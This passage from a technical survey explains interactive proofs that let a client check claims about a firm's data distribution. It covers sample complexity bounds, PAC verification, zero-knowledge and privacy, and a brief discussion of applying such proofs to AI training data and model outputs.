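A patient record of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible values, so the client couldn't draw anywhere near the square root of that number of samples. Herman and Rothblum therefore extended both protocols to distributions with bounded support. If the client knows an upper limit on the number of records in the dataset, N can stand for that limit instead of the number of possible records, which then adds only polylogarithmic factors in the 2025 protocol. The limit must be correct even if the firm is dishonest.

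The client saves samples only if ε, the accuracy it wants, is well above N^(−1/4). With a million records, √N/ε² is 100,000 at ε = 0.1 but about 1.1 million at ε = 0.03, which is more than the whole dataset. With 100 million records, it is about 11 million at ε = 0.03, or about a ninth of the dataset.

The proof is also limited to the dataset. A classifier that has memorized its training records can make no errors on them and still do badly on new ones. The proof also does not show that the records are representative, or that the firm trained its classifier as it described.

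### Claims about new data

In his lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who has supposedly collected a lot of good data and trained a good model. A buyer might measure the model's accuracy on fresh examples as 80%, but the buyer can't tell from this whether another model of the same kind would have reached 90%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff addressed this question in 2021 with PAC verification, named after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning. D is now a distribution that supplies new labelled examples, rather than a finite dataset. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must either reject or output a classifier whose error on D is within ε of the lowest error of any classifier in H. The aim is for verification to need fewer labelled examples than learning.

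One of their protocols also hides questions whose answers the verifier knows. Ngo and Kim (2026) explain in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that the protocol delegates a learning algorithm that needs labels for points it chooses, while the verifier has only random labelled examples. The verifier asks the prover for the labels and mixes in some points from its own examples.

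Much of the recent work aims for distribution-free verification, which must succeed for every D. Mutreja and Shafer proved that the verifier then needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Learning takes about d/ε² examples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) matches the lower bound for verification for classifiers defined by k intervals on a line, using O(√k/ε²) examples. It also gives a protocol for unions of k disjoint rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions. The protocol's sample complexity grows roughly as k^(6/7), with a large polynomial dependence on 1/ε.

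In their protocols, the prover sends a classifier and a full description of a distribution, as in Chiesa and Gur's. The verifier tests only whether every classifier in H has about the same error under the described distribution as under D, which is enough to tell whether the proposed classifier is nearly the best. Testing whether the description matches D in total variation distance would be impossible on a continuous domain. The number of examples the verifier needs depends on H instead of N. Bun and colleagues didn't try to keep the communication short.

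Ngo and Kim removed the interaction, so that a firm can publish one certificate for all of its clients. They consider algorithms that learn by querying averages over D, each to within τ, where each query can depend on earlier answers. Gradient descent can be written in this form. Answering k such queries takes about √k/τ² samples, because reusing the same data for queries that depend on it leads to overfitting. The certificate lists the answers. A client reruns the algorithm with these answers, which fixes all k queries before the client uses its own data. It then checks every answer on a single batch of O(log k/τ²) samples. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for the client's own distribution, even if the firm trained on a different one. The client still has to repeat the algorithm's steps, so it saves data but not computing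 time. The basic version covers algorithms that make no random choices.

For claims about a single model, a prover can reduce the number of outputs the verifier has to evaluate. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study measures such as accuracy, calibration and harmlessness. To check an average score with a gap of g between the thresholds, their verifier draws about 1/g² samples, gets the scores from the prover and rechecks only about 1/g of them. A prover that shifts the average by g has to falsify at least a fraction g of the scores, so a small spot check finds one. For g = 0.02, the verifier needs roughly 2,500 samples but only 50 evaluations, which helps if an expert has to judge each output. They also proved that the verifier can't generally use fewer samples. If the two sides' judges disagree by κ on average, the protocol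 requires g to be larger than 2κ, which could be a serious limit for contested judgments about harm.

### Could this work for AI systems?

Herman gave a talk to the ML and cryptography reading group at MIT in September 2025. The abstract includes, as an open question for discussion, whether similar proofs could provide a theoretical framework for verifying AI systems. An answer would have to specify which distribution the client is checking, such as a model's outputs or its training set, and which property that distribution should have.

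The protocols that need √N samples are poorly suited to language model outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 possible ten-word outputs, so √N is about 3 × 10^23. The bounded-support extension doesn't help, because language models typically give nearly every sequence some small probability. Bun and colleagues avoid the dependence on N by looking only for differences that a limited class of tests can detect, but someone has to choose the tests.

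The property is also hard to define. Alignment, for example, has no agreed definition that a computer could evaluate from a list of probabilities. Even for a precise rule, total variation distance can be too coarse. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a million outputs is within 0.000001 of one that never does, so a verifier working at ε = 0.1 would treat them as the same. Drawing several million outputs and checking each one would probably reveal the problem without any proof from the developer.

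A training set is more promising because it is finite. For a billion documents and ε = 0.1, √N/ε² is about 3 million documents. A developer's claim that the set is diverse could mean that it has many different documents, which is a label-invariant property, or that their contents vary, which isn't. But the client needs random documents from the real training set, and usually only the developer has it. If the developer picks the documents, it can take them from a more diverse set and give a valid proof about that set.

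## What the proofs cost, and which changes to the problem lower the cost

Herman and Rothblum's protocols reduce the number of samples the client needs, but the honest prover draws about N or more, enough to learn nearly all of D. Estimating entropy or support size takes almost that many samples anyway, but other claims can be tested with far fewer. Suppose a firm has run a tester on 10,000 samples and concluded that D is uniform on some subset of a million outcomes. The firm would like to convince a client of this without collecting a hundred times as much data.

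In October 2025, Herman and Rothblum proved that, for any fixed ε, the verifier can save a significant number of samples only if the honest prover uses on the order of N. Otherwise, the verifier needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples, as many as a tester.

### Why the prover has to learn so much

The distribution from the earlier example shows why a tester needs N^(2/3) samples here. It has N/2 outcomes of probability 1/N and N/6 outcomes of probability 3/N. Two draws from it coincide with probability 2/N, the same as for the uniform distribution on N/2 outcomes. Three draws coincide with probability 5/N², compared with 4/N² for the uniform distribution, but three-way collisions only start to appear at around N^(2/3) samples.

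To prove the bound, Herman and Rothblum show that a protocol with too few samples on both sides would yield a tester that can't exist. They consider a protocol for 2N outcomes in which the honest prover draws fewer than N/2 samples. They can assume the prover sends all its samples and the verifier works out what the prover would have said. This makes the message longer, but neither party needs more samples.

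The tester wants to know whether D, a distribution over N outcomes, is uniform on N/2 of them. It has no prover, so it plays both parts:

1. It defines a distribution Q over 2N outcomes. Half the time, a draw from Q is a draw from D. Otherwise it is a random member of K, a known set of N/2 additional outcomes.
2. It fakes the prover's message without using D. It draws samples from any uniform distribution on N outcomes, notes only the pattern of repeats, and fills in this pattern with random members of K.
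3. It draws the verifier's samples from Q.
4. It renames all 2N outcomes at random, in the same way in both lists, and lets the verifier decide.

If D is uniform on N/2 outcomes, Q is uniform on N outcomes, so the claim about Q is true. An honest prover's samples would come from both halves of Q, while the fake ones all come from K, but the verifier can't detect this after the renaming. The overlap between the two lists also looks right, because all possible outcomes of Q are equally likely, so the verifier's samples include each member of K as often as any other outcome. The verifier therefore accepts.

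If D is ε-far from uniform on any N/2 outcomes, Q is at least ε/2 away from satisfying the claim. The fake message is then a form of cheating, so the verifier rejects.

The tester therefore works, and it draws no more samples from D than the verifier would. Every tester needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples, so the verifier does too. The construction fails only if the honest prover draws so many samples that K is too small to fill in the pattern. Faking the message takes little computing power, so the bound also applies to argument systems such as the hash-tree protocol.

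The same argument works for other properties that contain a family of hard cases meeting three conditions. All distributions in the family must be the same up to renaming the outcomes, two copies side by side must form a member of the family for the doubled domain, and no outcome may have a probability above a constant times 1/N. One such property is an upper limit on the k-collision probability, Σ D(x)^k, which is the chance that k draws all match. The table shows the resources the verifier needs for fixed ε when the limit is a constant multiple of the smallest possible value, 1/N^(k−1).

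| Claim | Tester alone | Verifier, if the prover draws Õ(N) | Verifier, if the prover draws far fewer than N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an unknown subset | N^(2/3) | Õ(√N) | At least order N^(2/3) |
| Low k-collision probability | N^(1−1/k) | Õ(√N) | At least order N^(1−1/k) |
| Support size, distance from uniform | N/log N | Õ(√N) | More than N^0.99, or any other fixed power below 1 |

The last row leaves a narrow gap. A protocol could still exist in which the prover needs N/log N samples and the verifier N/log²N, or roughly 72,000 and 5,200 for a million outcomes. This method can't rule out such a protocol using Valiant and Valiant's pairs of hard-to-distinguish distributions, because they include outcomes with probability of order log²N/N, which is too high for the simulation.

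### Proofs that are cheap for both sides

A proof is doubly-sublinear if the verifier needs fewer samples than a tester and the honest prover needs fewer than learning D requires. *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) constructs properties that have such proofs.

In the simplest version, each outcome is a pair of numbers from a finite field, and D has the property if all its possible pairs lie on the graph of one polynomial of degree at most d. Any d points with different first coordinates lie on the graph of some such polynomial, so a tester with d samples can't tell whether they came from such a graph or are random points. The prover draws on the order of d/ε² samples, finds a polynomial that fits them and sends it to the verifier. The verifier draws about 1/ε² samples of its own and checks that they lie on the polynomial's graph.

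Goldreich and Rothblum make learning D much harder than testing it by attaching to each pair an arbitrary random bit that the property ignores. They also replace the single polynomial with many polynomials of low degree, so the prover has to send only those that the verifier's samples concern. The simulation argument doesn't apply to these properties because renaming the outcomes at random would destroy the polynomials. Goldreich and Rothblum call the properties artificial.

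In *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS* (2025), Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum found doubly-sublinear proofs for two natural claims: that two unknown distributions are far apart, and that one unknown distribution is far from uniform.

Their protocols extend the coin-flip game, in which the prover has to guess whether an outcome x was drawn from D or uniformly at random. Herman and Rothblum pointed out in 2022 that one round takes a single sample and a message of about log N bits. A prover that knows D does best by answering "from D" whenever D(x) is at least 1/N, which makes it right with probability (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the distance of D from uniform.

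A prover with only 10,000 samples from a million outcomes can't play this game well, because it has never seen most of the outcomes the verifier asks about. Goldreich and colleagues therefore let the verifier ask about many samples at once. For two distributions P and Q, the basic protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier flips t coins in secret. For each, it sends the prover a sample from P or from Q, depending on the coin.
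2. The prover draws m samples from P and m from Q. For each of the verifier's samples, it reports how often the outcome appears among its samples from P, minus how often it appears among those from Q.
3. The verifier adds up the numbers for the samples it drew from P and subtracts those for the samples from Q. It accepts if the total is positive, and flips a coin if it is zero.

A sample is more likely to collide with another sample from its own distribution than with one from the other distribution. Averaged over the coin, the difference between these two probabilities is

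½ Σ P(x)² + ½ Σ Q(x)² − Σ P(x)Q(x) = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²

which is at least 2ε²/N if P and Q are ε-far apart. The verifier's total is therefore positive on average. If P and Q are identical, the samples contain no information about the coins. Whatever the prover reports, a positive total is then exactly as likely as a negative one, and repeating the protocol exposes the false claim.

The total also has to stand out from random variation. This requires m to be about N/√t to compare two distributions, but only about N/t to show that one distribution isn't uniform. Comparing two distributions requires a larger m because P and Q can share a few fairly likely outcomes, which produce many collisions whether or not P and Q differ. In a comparison with the uniform distribution, such outcomes are themselves evidence of a difference.

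If N = 1,000,000 and the verifier has 100 samples, then ignoring ε, the prover needs about 100,000 samples to show that two distributions differ and about 10,000 to show that one isn't uniform. Testers would need about 10,000 samples for the first task and 1,000 for the second, and learning would take about a million.

The dependence on ε weakens this considerably. In the theorem for two distributions, the prover's sample count includes a factor of 1/ε⁴, which at ε = 0.1 raises it from 100,000 to a billion. Learning a distribution over a million outcomes to that accuracy takes only about 100 million samples, so the verifier would have to draw more than 10,000 before the prover needed fewer samples than learning requires. The protocol also guarantees rejection only if P and Q are exactly identical.

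### Why difference is easier to prove than sameness

Proving that P equals Q is a different problem from proving that P is far from Q, because the verifier only has to guard against false claims. Without a prover, the two are the same problem, since a tester has to tell the two cases apart either way.

To check a claim that P and Q are the same, the verifier has to find any difference from its own samples, and it needs at least about √N of them, as it does for uniformity. If the claim is that P and Q differ but they are actually identical, even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess the verifier's coin flips.

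The simulation argument can't rule out efficient proofs that a distribution is far from uniform either. To fake an honest prover's message, the tester would have to place D beside a known distribution that is far from uniform. The combination would then be far from uniform even if D were uniform, so the tester would never present the verifier with a false claim.

Canonne and colleagues argue that a buyer of data often wants to see that it differs from uniform. Nobody would pay for a dataset that looks like uniform noise, which anyone can generate. If the prover knows D exactly, the coin-flip game needs only a constant number of samples from the verifier, and it can tolerate small deviations from uniform. For example, to tell whether D is within distance 0.1 of uniform or at least 0.5 away, the verifier can play 100 rounds. The prover expects at most 55 correct answers in the first case and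 at least 75 in the second, give or take about 5. A tester would need about N/log N samples for this.

Canonne and colleagues extend the method to show that D is far from every member of a class of distributions, provided that members of the class can be learned from few samples, as log-concave distributions can. Being far from uniform doesn't make data valuable, though, since a seller with one record repeated a million times would also pass.

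### What the client learns about the firm's data

A seller who doesn't want to give away a histogram of D needs a zero-knowledge protocol. Canonne and colleagues call a protocol zero-knowledge if, whenever the claim is true, an algorithm with about as many samples as the client and no access to the prover can produce a nearly identical record of the conversation.

Repeating the coin-flip game doesn't meet this definition, because the share of correct answers reveals how far D is from uniform. Canonne and colleagues therefore combine several samples into each question, so that an honest prover is almost always right. The client already knows its own coin flips, so it can predict the answers and learns very little from them. However, the two thresholds have to be further apart, with the lower one below the square of the upper one. If the upper threshold is 0.5, for example, the lower one can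 be 0.1 but not 0.3.

The guarantee assumes that the client follows the protocol. In the basic game, a dishonest client could send any outcome and learn whether that outcome's probability under D was above 1/N. Canonne and colleagues leave protection against dishonest clients as an open problem.

They also consider several provers, each of whom knows only its own distribution. For example, a buyer might want to check that two sellers' datasets differ before paying for both. The buyer again needs only a constant number of samples, even though neither seller can work out alone which outcomes are more likely in its own data than in the other's. The sellers may share random bits in advance but can't communicate with each other during the protocol. Checking that D is uniform still takes about √N samples with more provers, because a tester can play all of them itself.

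### What the firm learns about the client's data

In the 2022 and 2023 protocols, the client sends its own samples to the firm, which is a problem if the samples are medical records. Public-coin protocols avoid this because the client sends only random bits and draws its samples from D after the conversation ends.

In Herman's public-coin protocol for label-invariant properties, the random bits select outcomes uniformly from the domain, and the prover states the probability of each under D. The verifier groups the outcomes by stated probability. It then draws two batches of samples from D and makes two checks on each group:

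- Collisions between the selected outcomes and the first batch show whether the average of D(x) is right.
- Three-way collisions between the selected outcomes and both batches show whether the average of D(x)² is right.

The variance of D(x) within a group is the average of D(x)² minus the square of the average of D(x). If both checks pass, the variance is close to zero, so nearly all the stated probabilities are about right. For example, an equal mix of outcomes with probabilities 1/N and 3/N has the right average for a stated probability of 2/N, but the squares of those probabilities average 5/N² instead of 4/N², which the second check detects.

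The protocol relies on three-way collisions, so it needs Õ(N^(2/3)) samples and the same order of communication. For a million outcomes, ignoring other factors, the verifier needs about 10,000 samples instead of 1,000. The honest prover still needs Õ(N) samples. Public coins keep the verifier's samples out of the conversation. They also make it easier to remove the interaction, because a standard cryptographic method lets the prover generate the random bits with a hash function.

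It isn't clear whether public-coin protocols need this many samples and this much communication. Chiesa and Gur's trade-off between message length and samples applies to every public-coin protocol, so for entropy or distance from uniform, the product of the verifier's samples and the communication must be at least close to N. The product is about N^(4/3) in Herman's protocol and N^(3/2) when the prover sends a full description. The known bounds allow a public-coin protocol with √N samples and √N communication, but nobody has found one.

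Even if the client sends no samples, its decision to accept or reject can reveal a little about them. Differential privacy limits such leaks. With privacy parameter η, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^η, or about 10% for η = 0.1. (The most common relaxation also permits a tiny additional change.)

*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* gives a general method that makes any public-coin protocol private but requires about 1/η times as many samples. For label-invariant properties, a modified version of Herman's protocol needs only about (N/η)^(2/3) samples. At η = 0.1, this multiplies the number of samples by about 4.6 instead of 10. The increase is smaller because the collision counts already vary at random, usually by more than the noise that privacy requires.

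Strict privacy removes the advantage of secret coins, at least for protocols with one question and one answer. If the privacy parameter η is below about 1/√s, where s is the number of samples, the verifier's message depends so little on its sample that the prover could work out a likely message itself. Any such protocol therefore has a public-coin version that uses nearly the same resources. The 2023 protocol satisfies a form of differential privacy, but only with η of order log s. This gives hardly any protection, because one record can change probabilities by a factor that grows with the sample size.

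The hash-tree protocol reveals the verifier's sample to the prover, because the verifier compares the committed distribution with D by asking for the probabilities of outcomes in that sample. An earlier version of the privacy paper included a private form of the protocol, but the November 2026 version withdrew it.

For simpler claims, privacy can add little to the number of samples the client needs. Suppose the firm claims that the answers to the twenty yes-or-no questions are independent of one another. It sends the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question, 40 numbers in total, and the client tests whether its samples match the distribution they imply. This takes on the order of √N/(ε√η) + √N/ε² samples, so privacy adds little unless η is below ε².

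### Letting the client compare two outcomes

The verifier can check claims of sameness with fewer than √N samples if it has a better way to examine D. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (2025), Biswas, Bun and colleagues let the verifier name two outcomes and receive a draw from D restricted to those two. If the outcomes have probabilities 3/N and 1/N, the first comes up three times in four on average, so a few dozen draws give a rough estimate of the ratio.

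Such comparisons work even if no outcome is sampled twice. If D is uniform on only half of the outcomes, comparing random pairs will soon reveal an outcome with probability zero. But comparisons alone aren't enough for every label-invariant property. Biswas and colleagues proved that a verifier without a prover sometimes needs at least on the order of N^(1/3) queries. With a prover, it needs only polylog(N) samples and queries, and Õ(√N) communication.

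The verifier draws a small sample, asks the prover for the bucket of each outcome, and uses comparisons to check the ratios between the stated probabilities. A prover can defeat this simple version by shifting every answer by the same number of buckets. If D is uniform on N^(1/4) outcomes and the prover claims it is uniform on √N outcomes, the two outcomes in every comparison are equally likely, just as they would be if the claim were true.

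To detect the shift, the verifier needs the actual probability of some outcome as a reference point. Biswas and colleagues' main technical step is a protocol for obtaining such a probability with the prover's help. The verifier needs a reference point in each bucket with a significant share of the samples, because comparing outcomes with very different probabilities can take as many as N queries.

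The protocol's number of rounds grows with log N, whereas the 2023 protocol uses two messages. A more serious restriction is that the comparison queries must be answered honestly. A client that can only collect ordinary samples can't get the answers itself, and it can't rely on the firm for them, because the firm could make any two outcomes look equally likely.
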